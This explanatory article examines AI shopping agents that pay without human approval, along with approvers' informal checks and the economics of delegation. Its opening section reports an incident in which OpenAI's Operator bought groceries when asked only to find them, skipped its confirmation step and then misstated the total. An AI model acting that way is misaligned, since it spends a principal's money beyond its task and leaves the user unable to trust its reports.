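# AI agents that buy without human approval: what the approver contributed and what can replace it

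## What does it mean for an AI agent to buy without a person in the loop?

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal in ordinary language and works through the steps towards it, usually by operating a web browser or calling other software. When the goal is a purchase, those steps can include payment. Online shops and company purchasing systems were designed for a person to approve each purchase before payment, either a buyer who presses the order button or a manager who signs off a request. An unattended purchase is one that an AI agent completes without a person approving that particular transaction. Some products now allow unattended purchases, but the best-known consumer agent still asks for approval first.

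One early unattended purchase happened by mistake. On 7 February 2025, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, the newspaper columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, a browser-using agent that OpenAI had released as a preview, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. His Washington Post column *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes what followed. Operator needed logins to search grocery delivery sites, and those accounts held saved credit cards. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order, and switched to another, Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app sent a phone alert about a purchase.

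The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery added $7.99, service fees $4, a tip $3, priority handling $3 and a bag 25 cents, for a total of $31.43. Operator reported the purchase afterwards and gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before significant or irreversible actions, including purchases. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that Fowler's case was not the only one. It had also begun work on stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests.

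Operator was asked to find eggs but bought them, which is overreach, an action beyond its task. The safeguard against overreach also failed, because no confirmation prompt appeared. Fowler would surely have refused a $31.43 carton, but a prompt might not have shown that price, since Operator had the total wrong.

### Where a person used to decide

A purchase has about seven steps, and in each of them somebody traditionally made a decision.

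| Step | A shopper | A purchasing department |
|---|---|---|
| Need | notices the eggs have run out | a team requests an item and a budget holder accepts the need |
| Search | picks shops to look in and decides when to stop | a buyer looks for suppliers or asks for quotes |
| Choice | settles on an offer | a buyer compares offers and a manager agrees |
| Order | presses the button | a buyer issues a purchase order |
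| Payment | picks a card and glances at the total | accounts staff compare the invoice with the order and pay |
| Receipt | opens the box | receiving staff confirm the delivery |
| Dispute | returns the goods or complains | a buyer or accountant takes it up with the supplier |

A shopper makes the final choice, places the order and pays with one click at the checkout, while a firm spreads the same decisions over several people and several days.

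AI agents took over search first, then much of the choosing. Payment took longer to automate, for a technical reason. According to the research firm Forrester, in late 2025 an AI agent could fill a cart and enter the customer's details at the checkout, but could not safely or compliantly pay with the customer's own card data. It had to return the checkout to the customer or use a commercial card that a payments company had issued to the AI platform. Some early adopters gave their AI agents the card number. Operator avoided this problem because Instacart already had Fowler's card on file.

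Payment companies have since built ways for AI agents to pay, so whether a person approves is now mostly a design decision. The first step is also shifting to agents. Muse, a personal agent that Meta (2026) launched in September, makes suggestions unprompted and can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. People still mostly handle receipt and disputes, and the law on who pays for an unwanted purchase matters more when a buyer first learns of it from a card alert.

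### Principal, agent and approver

In economics and law, the principal is the person or organisation that pays for a purchase and is meant to benefit from it. An agent is anyone or anything, human or not, that acts for a principal. An approver is a person who must say yes before a purchase goes through.

A shopper with no AI agent is the principal, the buyer and the approver. In a company, these roles are separate. The company is the principal, the employee who places orders is its agent, and the manager who approves them is another agent, also making decisions about the company's money. A shopper who hands the buying to an AI agent separates the roles in a similar way, because the AI agent places the orders and the shopper only has to approve them. Removing that approval raises the same question a company faces when it lets staff buy without a signature, which is whether the agent's decisions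 will be close enough to the ones the principal would have made.

The two settings differ in what the approver knows. A shopper knows what the household wants and has good reason to care about the price. A manager may know little about the item but a good deal about the budget and what other teams have already ordered. The same product can serve both settings. Robinhood, a US brokerage, sells individual customers a card for AI agents, and The Paypers, a payments news site, lists recurring supply orders for small businesses among the card's intended uses.

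### Degrees of involvement

A person can be "in the loop" in several ways. In the strictest, the person approves each purchase after seeing the item, the seller and the total.

A person can instead approve a plan and leave the purchases to the agent. AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* describes a 2025 test in which the writer gave Operator the airports for a family trip, ruled out connecting flights and no-frills airlines, and told it to avoid the children's term dates. Operator then stopped to ask for permission to book. If the writer had agreed to the itinerary and left the bookings to Operator, they would have approved the trip but not the final fares or the sellers.

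Rules set in advance are looser still. The principal fixes a monthly cap, a list of permitted categories or a maximum price, and the AI agent buys whatever fits. Nobody considers each purchase, so the principal has to anticipate what a person would have objected to when setting the rules. Review afterwards relies on a statement, a notification or an audit trail, and can only undo what has already happened. Fowler's phone alert served as this kind of review, though nobody had planned it to.

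An AI agent can complete unattended purchases under every arrangement except approval of each purchase. Payment standards label these purchases "human not present". Mixed arrangements are common. For example, a customer might let small purchases through under a rule and require approval for large ones. This is a simple form of escalation, which means sending a purchase to a reviewer instead of letting it proceed automatically.

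*Autonomous Agents Challenge Retailers to Earn Trust*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, argues that people can keep control without approving every action, provided they have the authority to set boundaries, pause the AI agent and reverse its decisions. That works for a toaster the shop will take back, but less well for a non-refundable fare, where the power to reverse is worth little and mistakes have to be caught before payment.

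### What the products do in late 2026

Muse has become the most visible consumer product of this kind. It keeps working after the user closes the app, but Meta says it checks with the user before a purchase. Stripe, the payments company that handles its checkout, says the user approves the total in the chat every time. Muse can pay directly at more than a million businesses that accept Link, Stripe's consumer wallet. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase.

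That last detail is an improvement on Operator, which had access to a usable card and got the user's confirmation only if the model asked for it. If the card is created only after approval, an AI agent that skips the question should have nothing to pay with. The protection is weaker at any shop where the user has a card on file and has given Muse the login. There Meta relies on a second program, the Sentinel, which runs separately on the same machine and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

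Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October that more than 10 million people had used Muse (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *扎克伯格：Muse六周狂揽千万用户，算力却成最大瓶颈*, reported from the same call that more than a quarter of users were buying things through Muse, at an average of over $200 a purchase. Volume in the first week exceeded expectations by so much that Meta asked Stripe to raise its credit limits. These are Meta's own figures for an earnings call, and it has a financial interest in more buying and fewer interruptions because it plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps to complete.

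OpenAI folded Operator into a broader ChatGPT agent in July 2025. AARP reported at the time that the new agent also asks permission before a purchase.

Robinhood lets customers decide whether their AI agents need approval to buy. Its card for AI agents, introduced in May 2026, is a virtual card attached to the customer's ordinary one. It works with Claude, Codex and any other AI agent that supports a common connection standard. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* page, customers can set hard limits, turn on transaction approvals or revoke access at any time. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* reports that they can require approval for every transaction or only for those above a chosen amount. A customer who leaves approvals off and sets a monthly cap has authorised unattended purchases up to that cap.

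Fortune (2026) called Robinhood the first big retail brand to offer such a card, with around 700,000 Gold customers. That number counts everyone who could use the card, whether or not they do. Stripe and Ramp, a company that manages business spending, also offer virtual cards for AI agents.

Inside companies, some AI agents work on the earlier steps of a purchase. For the past year, Cribl, a data management company, has used an AI agent from the procurement software firm Zip to read its contracts, identify where it may be overpaying and draft emails asking vendors for lower prices, The Information reports. This valuable work covers search, choice and some haggling, but it doesn't commit Cribl to a purchase.

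### What retailers allow

A marketplace may bar an AI agent from buying even when the agent's principal allows it. Since 20 February 2026, eBay's user agreement has barred automated tools that lack eBay's permission, including "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". The blog Value Added Resource first spotted the change and compared the old and new wording in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*. The agreement already prohibited robots and scrapers in general, and the update added the specific reference to orders placed without human review.

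Human approval does not guarantee an agent access to a store. Meta's Muse asks its user before every purchase, but Amazon began blocking it on 20 September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon complained that Meta had given no notice, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and that it appeared to capture customers' credentials, according to The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026). Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment details. Bishop places the dispute in a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer, and Amazon has its own shopping agents to protect.

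Other retailers set different limits on AI agents. QVC lets them complete purchases, while the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let AI agents use its own checkout, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). When a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket.

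These policies are hard to enforce. Visa (2026) found in its annual shopping index that only 23% of merchants can tell AI-driven traffic from human traffic. That traffic is also growing. *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026) cites data from the security company HUMAN showing that Muse accounted for an average of 72% of daily AI-agent requests a month after its launch. Most of those requests went to product and search pages.

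### What people say they will delegate

Most survey respondents want help with shopping but don't want to hand over the final purchase. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* comes closest to asking about unattended purchases as current products offer them. Three-quarters of the online adults it surveyed in the US, UK and Canada were uncomfortable letting an AI agent complete a purchase and pay, even if they could set spending limits and rules beforehand. The few who accepted the idea were thinking of routine purchases, cheap items or strict preset conditions.

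Signicat, a Norwegian digital identity company, surveyed 4,050 account holders in nine European countries who had applied for a financial product in the past year. According to *歐洲最新調查：近七成消費者拒絕AI代客結帳*, from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (2026), 65% welcomed AI help with finding information or filling in forms, but 69% would not let AI pay for them. More would trust AI with low-value purchases (19%) than with high-value ones (8%). When asked about control, 39% wanted to keep final approval of the payment and 32% wanted a way to interrupt or override the AI.

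Two more surveys show the same gap. In a survey of 1,000 Australian online shoppers by PayPal Australia and the e-commerce software company Commerce, 63% were interested in trying an AI shopping agent, but only 4% wanted AI assistance at the point of payment (Tarre, 2026, *Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout*). Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to merchants, found that 55% of 2,000 US and UK consumers were uncomfortable with AI agents buying for them (Digital Transactions, 2026, *Many Consumers Say ‘No Thanks’ to Agent-Based Payments*).

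Some results are far more favourable, but they depend on how the question was worded or who was asked. In Visa's index, most consumers would let AI agents buy for them "if the right guardrails are in place". Respondents could interpret that phrase as they liked, and for many the right guardrail may well be a request for approval. When Forrester specified limits and rules as the guardrails, most people still said no. Visa also reports that 23% of US consumers trust generative AI to handle payments and that the figure rises to 61% when Visa secures the transaction, a finding in which Visa has a commercial interest. TechRepublic's *Black Friday Sees Surge in AI-Assisted Shopping in UK* reports that 85% would trust AI to order and pay automatically, but this is 85% of the 22% of UK adults who already planned to use AI for their seasonal shopping, or about 19% of everyone asked.

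These surveys record how people expect to feel about something few of them have tried, and such answers can change with experience. Forrester expects the change to be slow. It points to Apple Pay, which only about one in four US online adults had used in the previous three months, more than a decade after its launch. Muse passed 10 million users in six weeks, with a request for approval before every payment.

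## What does a human approver contribute besides consent?

A person who approves a purchase consents to the principal's money going to this seller for this item. A rule fixed in advance can provide the same consent. But approvers, unlike rules, often notice problems that nobody asked them to look for.

Suppose a clinic spends $400 a month on printer toner, and its AI agent finds a year's supply for $3,900, a saving of $900. The cartridges are the right ones, and the clinic has bought from the seller before. But the clinic will replace its printers next month, the seller's bank details changed last week, and only $1,000 remains in the quarter's budget.

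| Fact | Who knows it | Written record | Why that person would raise it unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The printers go next month | the office manager who arranged the new lease | the lease and a few emails, but nothing in the toner orders | a cupboard full of useless cartridges is easy to picture |
| The seller's bank details changed last week | the bookkeeper who entered the new account number | the supplier file, where it looks like a routine update | a new account just before an unusually large order is odd, and the bookkeeper would have to explain a lost payment |
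| $1,000 remains in the budget | the practice manager | the accounts, which may omit bills still to come | the same money has to cover gloves and repairs |

If the new printers take different cartridges, the clinic will have paid $3,900 for about $400 of usable toner. If a thief supplied the new bank details, it will lose the whole $3,900 and receive nothing. The budget is the weakest objection. The clinic would overspend the quarter by $2,900, but if nothing else were wrong, it would still be better off over the year, and someone with the authority to move money might well do so.

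The example contains three informal checks, which are things an approver notices without being told to look. Context is knowing facts about the principal's circumstances that change what a purchase is worth. Suspicion is a sense that the offer, seller or request may not be genuine. Budget awareness is knowing how much money remains and what else it has to pay for.

An AI agent with access to the lease, the supplier file and the accounts could find all three facts, but it would need a reason to check the printer lease when buying toner. A human approver may not know all three either, especially in a large organisation.

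### Context

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), an argument against central economic planning, gives the classic account of why this kind of knowledge is hard to hand over. Hayek wrote that planners can collect statistics and scientific knowledge, but not "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Almost everybody has a little of this knowledge that others lack. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Such knowledge is useful only if the person who has it makes the decision or takes an active part in it, for example by approving a purchase.

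Hayek thought that local knowledge spread largely through prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without needing to know why. AI agents can compare prices quickly, so they benefit from this too. But the price of toner reflects the market for toner and contains no information about one clinic's printers. A low price might even be a bad sign if sellers are clearing stock for a printer model that other customers have already retired.

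Some knowledge is harder still to pass on because people cannot fully put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People can pick out a familiar face among thousands, for example, but usually can't say how. Similarly, a bookkeeper may feel that an email doesn't sound like the supplier without being able to point to the wrong word.

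The printer replacement is different, because the office manager could explain it in one sentence if asked. Much of what approvers know is probably like this, unwritten only because nobody has needed to write it down. People can express even tacit knowledge with the right prompting. Polanyi described how police helped witnesses reconstruct a face by showing them pictures of noses and mouths.

Neither Hayek nor Polanyi wrote about purchase approvals, and both offered arguments, not measurements. Approvers plausibly use context to stop bad purchases, and it is easy to find single cases where that could have helped. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), for example, an AI agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. It is much less clear how often an approver's knowledge of context changes the outcome.

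### Suspicion

The changed bank details in the toner example are the usual sign of payment-redirection fraud, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or colleague and asks for payment to a new account. The FBI counts this as a form of business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a business email account to obtain money transfers. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, up from 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in 2024 (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). Losses in 2025 averaged about $123,000 a complaint, and only investment fraud cost victims more in total.

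The standard defence is a call-back check, in which somebody rings the supplier to confirm a change of account before paying into it. An FBI notice reproduced in *FBI updates PSA on business email scam* (2015) advised companies to use a number they already had, because a number given in a fraudulent email would connect them to the thief. It also listed a second sign-off by company staff among the measures businesses had adopted for changes to a vendor's payment location. The FBI (2024) still recommends verifying such changes through a second channel.

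A company can require the call, and then it doesn't depend on anyone being suspicious. Suspicion matters where there is no such rule, or where the request is odd in a way the rule doesn't cover.

The FBI's figures can't show how good people are at stopping fraudulent payments. They count complaints and losses, so an attempt that an alert bookkeeper stopped may never appear in them. They do include some very large payments that nobody stopped before the money was sent. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. A Missouri home buyer had sent over $1.3 million to the same account in March, and the FBI had asked for a freeze on it. The record of that earlier fraud led the receiving bank to query the new wire, and the city's bank recalled the money.

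The evidence on fraud by insiders is better. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 workplace frauds that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, compared with 15% for internal audit, 13% for management review and about 3% for automated monitoring of transactions or data. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

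So there is good evidence that people who notice things are valuable, but less evidence that approvers are, because ACFE doesn't report how many of the employees who gave tips had approved anything. A tip might come from a storeroom clerk who never saw the toner arrive. Customers and vendors could also still complain if a company removed its approvers. The closest match to an approver's work is management review, at 13%.

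The low figure for automated monitoring is also hard to interpret, because a method's share of detections depends on how many organisations use it as well as on how well it works. ACFE found that active methods, such as monitoring and account reconciliation, uncovered fraud up to four times faster than passive ones, such as a confession or a call from the police.

### Budget awareness

An approver can learn the state of a budget from the accounts, but people spending their own money also feel immediate discomfort at parting with it. Behavioural economists call this the pain of paying. In *The Red and the Black*, Prelec and Loewenstein (1998) proposed that people keep a kind of mental double-entry account, in which the pleasure of consuming something and the pain of paying for it affect each other. A ticking taxi meter, for example, makes the ride less enjoyable.

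The meter is also useful, because a passenger who watches it knows what the ride costs and can decide whether to take a taxi next time. Prelec and Loewenstein saw a conflict between these effects, because thinking about the cost makes people enjoy things less but helps them make better decisions.

This gives households a reason to want unattended purchases. Prelec (2009) called the intrusion of payment into enjoyment a "moral tax" and described how people try to avoid it. For a $1,200 holiday, 63% of respondents preferred to pay in six monthly instalments before the trip rather than after it, although paying early costs them interest. For a washer and dryer at the same price, 76% preferred to pay after delivery. Thinking about money spoils a holiday more easily than it spoils the use of a washing machine. An AI agent that restocks the kitchen unprompted would spare its principal many small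 reminders of what things cost, and some people would gladly pay for that.

*The Red and the Black* implies that people will pay off debts for short-lived pleasures sooner than debts for durable goods, which they can still enjoy while they pay. *The red, the black, and the plastic*, a study of 1.8 million credit card accounts, supports this prediction. It found that repayment was 10 percentage points more likely when the debt was for non-durable goods.

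The best-known experiment on whether the pain of paying restrains spending is by Drazen Prelec and Duncan Simester, published in 2001 and summarised in lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare. Business students at MIT submitted sealed bids for a pair of Boston Celtics basketball tickets. The highest bidder would win but pay only the second-highest bid, so students had no reason to bid less than the tickets were worth to them. Half the students expected to pay in cash within 24 hours and half by credit card. The average bid was $29 for cash and $61 for credit card.

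*Less cash, more splash?* (Schomburgk, Belli and Hoffmann, 2024) later found a much smaller effect. It combined 392 results from 71 papers and found that people spend more when they pay without cash, by about one-seventh of a standard deviation on average (g = 0.135). The effect was larger for purchases meant to impress other people and close to zero for tips and donations. It has weakened over the years, perhaps because people have got used to paying by card.

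The pain of paying remains the leading explanation. If this pain holds people back, they should spend more freely with methods that delay the payment, such as credit cards, than with those that take the money at once. But Schomburgk and colleagues found no difference between the two in their main analysis.

All these experiments compare ways for a person to pay, and a person who taps a card has still decided to buy something. An unattended purchase removes that decision. The effect on spending could be larger than that of switching from cash to cards, or smaller if the AI agent buys only what is on a list. A modest link between how consumers pay and how much they spend is well documented, but extending it to AI agents is a plausible guess.

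This is harder to apply to a company. The clinic's practice manager isn't spending their own money and may feel no pain. Their objection to the toner would come from knowing that the clinic needs the $1,000 for something else.

### Delay and accountability

The time approval takes can also be useful. If the practice manager leaves the toner request until Monday, the office manager may mention the new printers before then. Fraudsters try to keep their victims from taking that time. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* page advises people to be especially careful when someone requesting a payment presses them to act quickly, and an FBI campaign reported by the Columbus Banner Press tells people to "Take a Beat" before handing over money. In 2015 some banks told the FBI that they were holding customers' international wire requests longer to check them.

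A delay before a payment is more useful than rushing to recover the money afterwards. The FBI's recovery team tried to freeze $1.16 billion in stolen transfers in 2025 and froze 58% of it. Attempts to freeze the rest came too late or failed for other reasons.

There is less evidence that ordinary shoppers use a pause to reconsider. Schomburgk and Belli (2024) suggest that the extra effort of using cash could help people "by providing a moment to pause" and ask whether they need the item, but their meta-analysis did not test this. A good offer may also expire during the delay. Software can hold an order overnight without an approver, but somebody still has to look at the order again to reconsider it.

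Accountability means that the approver may have to justify the decision to someone else, such as the clinic's partners or a spouse who opens the card statement. Expecting to do so gives the approver a reason to check the order more carefully. Prelec speculates that people want to be able to justify a payment, even if only to themselves, by pointing to a specific benefit. ACFE argues that people may be less likely to commit fraud if they expect it to be detected. Employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators in its cases, but the threat of dismissal would not deter an AI agent.

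Accountability plausibly makes approvers more careful, but more care does not always lead to better purchases. A manager who would be blamed for a cupboard of useless toner but get no credit for saving $900 has a reason to refuse good offers as well as bad ones.

### Approvers with faults of their own

So far we have assumed that the approver is attentive, honest and sensible. Many are not, so an AI agent should be compared with the approvers that people and companies actually have.

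Shoppers approve their own impulse purchases, and the MIT students who bid twice as much by card were free to bid less. Some people seem to know they are prone to overspending. Prelec points out that by 2006 Americans used debit cards for more transactions than credit cards, even though credit cards offer a free short-term loan and better rewards. He lists self-control among the things people want from a way of paying. An AI agent that buys only what is on the list could be an improvement for someone who buys too much at the checkout.

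In organisations, the person who approves purchases may misuse that power. Corruption, which includes kickbacks, bid rigging and conflicts of interest, featured in 45% of ACFE's cases, with a median loss of $150,000. Managers made up 41% of perpetrators and owners or executives another 16%, so more than half held the kinds of positions that usually approve spending. An office manager whose cousin sells toner might turn down the $3,900 offer to protect the cousin's sales. Requiring a second signature does little to prevent fraud if both signatories are involved. Frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for those by one person.

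Honest approvers miss things too. The typical fraud in ACFE's cases ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, and the typical billing scheme, in which a company pays for fictitious, inflated or personal purchases, ran for 14. Yet 84% of the perpetrators had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. More than half of the frauds happened because the company lacked a control or somebody overrode one. These cases include only detected frauds, so we can't use them to count the frauds that approvers prevented or that nobody found. Experiments can measure approvers' errors more directly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) counted the unwanted actions that people let through.

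## What does the economics of delegation say about giving up the power to approve?

Even a careful approver lets some bad purchases through and blocks some good ones, so a principal has to weigh approval against the alternatives. Economists have worked on this problem for half a century, mostly by studying managers and employees who spend an owner's money. They have found that giving up approval can make sense even when the agent would spend the money a little differently than the principal would. But some of their reasoning about people fails when the agent is software.

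### Agency cost

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, studied companies whose managers own only some of the shares, or none. They opened with Adam Smith's remark that company directors, who manage other people's money, can't be expected to watch over it with "the same anxious vigilance" that partners give their own.

The same problem arises whenever one person delegates decisions to another. The agent won't always decide as the principal would like, and trying to prevent this costs money. Jensen and Meckling called the total "agency cost" and divided it into three parts.

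| Part | What it covers | Example with an employee | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | what the principal spends on watching and limiting the agent | a manager's time spent reading requests | software that checks each order |
| Bonding | what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour | a promise to repay purchases that break the rules | a provider's promise to refund mistaken orders |
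| Residual loss | the cost of decisions that still differ from the best ones for the principal | a dearer brand that the employee happens to like | toner for printers that are about to go |

Jensen and Meckling counted budget restrictions and operating rules as monitoring, so a clinic that replaces its approver with a monthly cap is still monitoring, but at a lower cost. Accepting more bad purchases can be worth it if the total cost of monitoring and bad purchases falls. Suppose that approving every order takes $1,000 of staff time a year and prevents $1,500 of bad purchases, while a spending rule costs $100 a year to run and prevents $1,000 of bad purchases. The rule lets through $500 more in bad purchases but saves $900 in monitoring costs, leaving the clinic $400 better off.

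Approvers who work for the principal are agents too and bring agency costs of their own. Jensen and Meckling observed that these costs arise at every level of an organisation.

The residual loss is the hardest part to measure because it depends on what the ideal decision would have been. A clinic can add up its staff time, but it has no record of the money it would have saved with a cheaper supplier it never heard of.

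### Limits in place of approval

A principal who stops approving purchases has to decide what the agent may do alone. The economist Bengt Holmström turned this into a mathematical problem in a 1978 doctoral thesis and a 1984 paper. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) describes the two as the foundation of later research. In his model, the agent knows something that the principal doesn't, such as how much a job needs. The principal can't pay the agent according to the result, but can choose which decisions to permit. The agent then picks the permitted decision it likes best.

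Suppose the right amount to spend on a purchase is somewhere between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. The agent knows the right amount but always prefers to spend $10 more. The principal knows about the extra $10 but not the right amount. The principal's loss is the square of the error, so a $20 error is four times as bad as a $10 error, and spending too little is as bad as spending too much by the same amount.

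With no limit, the agent spends $10 too much every time, and the loss is 10² = 100. The principal could instead allow no discretion and fix the spend at $50, the average right amount. That removes the bias, but the spend can now be wrong by up to $50 in either direction, and the mean squared loss is 100²/12, or about 833. The principal therefore does better with no limit, because the agent's knowledge of the right amount reduces the loss by far more than its overspending adds.

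A cap does better than either. Call the cap c and the right amount x. If x is below c − 10, the agent spends $10 too much, as before, and the loss is 100. If x is above c − 10, the agent runs into the cap and spends c, and the loss is (c − x)². The average over all values of x is

L(c) = (1/100) × [100(c − 10) + (1,000 + (100 − c)³)/3]

The first term in the square brackets comes from purchases below the cap, and the second from purchases that reach it. The loss is smallest where the slope of this function is zero:

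dL/dc = (1/100) × [100 − (100 − c)²] = 0

So 100 − c = 10, and the best cap is $90. (The other solution, $110, is a cap the agent would never exceed.) Putting 90 into the first formula gives a loss of 86.67.

The same answer follows without calculus. Under a $90 cap, the agent spends the full $90 whenever the right amount is between $80 and $100, and those amounts average $90. A lower cap would be too low on average for the purchases it affected, and a higher one would be too high.

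| Rule | Mean squared loss | Equivalent to being out every time by |
|---|---|---|
| Always spend $50 | 833 | $28.87 |
| No cap | 100 | $10.00 |
| Cap of $90 | 87 | $9.31 |

The cap helps only a little because it leaves most of the overspending in place. For four purchases in five, the right amount is under $80 and the agent still spends $10 too much. All of the gain comes from the other fifth, where the mean loss falls from 100 to 33, although half of those purchases now get too little money. Across all purchases, the average overspend falls only from $10 to $8.

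A cap matters more when the agent is more extravagant.

| Agent prefers to overspend by | Best cap | Loss with no cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $98 | 4 | 3.9 |
| $10 | $90 | 100 | 87 |
| $30 | $70 | 900 | 540 |
| $50 | $50 | 2,500 | 833 |

If an agent wants to spend $30 more than the principal would, leaving it uncapped is worse for the principal than fixing the budget, but capping it at $70 is much better. An agent that wants to spend $50 more always spends up to the cap, so the principal gets no benefit from what the agent knows and might as well fix the amount. If the agent wants only $2 more, even the best cap makes almost no difference. These cases illustrate Holmström's more general result, which Hajiaghayi and Shin summarise as giving the agent more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's.

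Real purchases aren't spread evenly between $0 and $100, but similar rules work well under weaker assumptions. In *Optimal Delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek found that the principal should permit a single unbroken range of decisions when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Their earlier paper, *Relational Delegation* (2004), studied a principal who deals with a series of agents. Without assuming that every amount is equally likely, it found that a threshold works best when the bias is small.

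The principal may not know the size of the bias either. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, showed that a principal who is averse enough to large errors should still set one cap for every agent. A principal who is less averse to them should let agents choose among different terms, so that their choices reveal something about them.

If the principal simply told the agent to subtract $10, an employee who wants the extra money could overstate what the job needs, and the principal would have no way to check.

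### A purchasing division that spends too freely

Holmström's agent only picks an amount, but a real buyer also has to deal with a seller who knows things the buyer doesn't. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) models an organisation that leaves its purchasing to a division. The division knows how useful the goods are, the supplier knows what they cost to produce, and the organisation knows neither. The division offers the supplier a menu of quantities, each with a price, and the supplier picks one or rejects them all.

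A unit of the goods that is worth b to the division is worth v(b) to the organisation, which is the same or lower. Buying a quantity q for a payment t therefore gives the division bq − t and the organisation v(b)q − t. Both count the payment in full, but the division is too keen on the goods, perhaps because it ignores what other departments could do with the money or because the supplier is paying kickbacks.

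The organisation does best by leaving the division alone up to a limit. When b is below some cutoff, the division can offer the supplier whatever menu it likes. When b is above the cutoff, the division has to buy as though the goods were only as useful as the cutoff. The organisation can achieve this by capping the division's expected spending. (The proof needs a technical condition on how likely the different values of b are.)

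The organisation can let an overspending division haggle as it likes, because both want to pay as little as possible for whatever quantity they buy. They disagree only about how much to buy. A flat limit on the quantity in each deal could make things worse, because it might stop the division from buying more when the supplier turns out to be cheap.

A cap on expected spending is hard to enforce because it depends on the deals the division might have made, not just the one it made. Thereze and Vaidya found a simpler rule that works equally well if higher-cost suppliers are more common than lower-cost ones. The organisation sets a maximum price for each quantity, and the division may make any deal at or below that price. For a clinic that uses $400 of toner a month, the maximum might be $400 for one month's supply, $1,150 for three months' and $4,000 for a year's.

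Software could easily check an order against such a list, but it would approve the clinic's $3,900 order for a year of toner that won't fit next month's printers. In the model, the buyer knows how useful the goods are, but the clinic's AI agent didn't know how useful the toner would be.

### Formal and real authority

These models take the approver out of each purchase. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, considered what happens when the approver stays. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who must sign every order has formal authority, but if the manager signs whatever arrives, the employee who writes the orders has real authority.

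In their model, a manager and an employee each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. In purchasing, the projects could be offers from different suppliers. The manager has probability E of learning what the offers are worth, and the employee has probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder. Some offers are so bad that buying nothing is better than choosing at random.

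If the manager has learned what the offers are worth, the manager picks the best one, whatever the employee proposes. If only the employee has learned this, the manager approves the employee's favourite. If neither has, they buy nothing.

It therefore makes sense for a manager who knows nothing about a purchase to rubber-stamp it, because the employee's favourite may not be the manager's but is better than a guess. An approver who doesn't read the requests has only formal authority, so a principal who removes that approver gives up little real control.

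Suppose that the best offer is worth B to the manager, and that the employee's favourite is worth αB on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests match. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the manager can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

Because e depends on E, the manager should not necessarily investigate as much as time allows. The employee gains a private benefit, b, from getting a favourite offer through. Finding one makes a difference only when the manager doesn't already have a preferred offer, which happens with probability 1 − E. So the employee keeps searching only until (1 − E)b no longer covers the cost of a little more effort. The employee therefore has less reason to search when the manager is more likely to overrule them.

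Suppose the best offer is worth $100 and the employee's chance of finding a good offer, e, equals 1 − E, where E is the share of purchases the employee expects the manager to investigate. If the employee expects the manager to investigate half of all purchases, the employee has only a 50% chance of finding a good offer.

| Manager investigates | Expected value if interests match well (α = 0.8) | Expected value if they match badly (α = 0.4) |
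|---|---|---|
| no purchases | $80 | $40 |
| half of purchases | $70 | $60 |
| every purchase | $100 | $100 |

If an employee is trustworthy, a manager who checks half of the purchases does worse than one who checks none, even before counting the hours spent checking. Checking every purchase gives the best purchases but leaves little reason to have a buyer. If the employee is less trustworthy, any amount of checking helps.

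A manager can encourage the employee further by giving up formal authority. The employee can then be sure that nobody will overrule a good find, even when the manager prefers something else. But the manager loses control over cases where their interests differ.

The power to overrule also affects what an employee tells the manager. Aghion and Tirole show that when the manager's and employee's interests differ enough, the employee will withhold information that would make the manager's investigation easier, because a better-informed manager is more likely to interfere. An employee who can't be overruled doesn't have this reason to withhold information.

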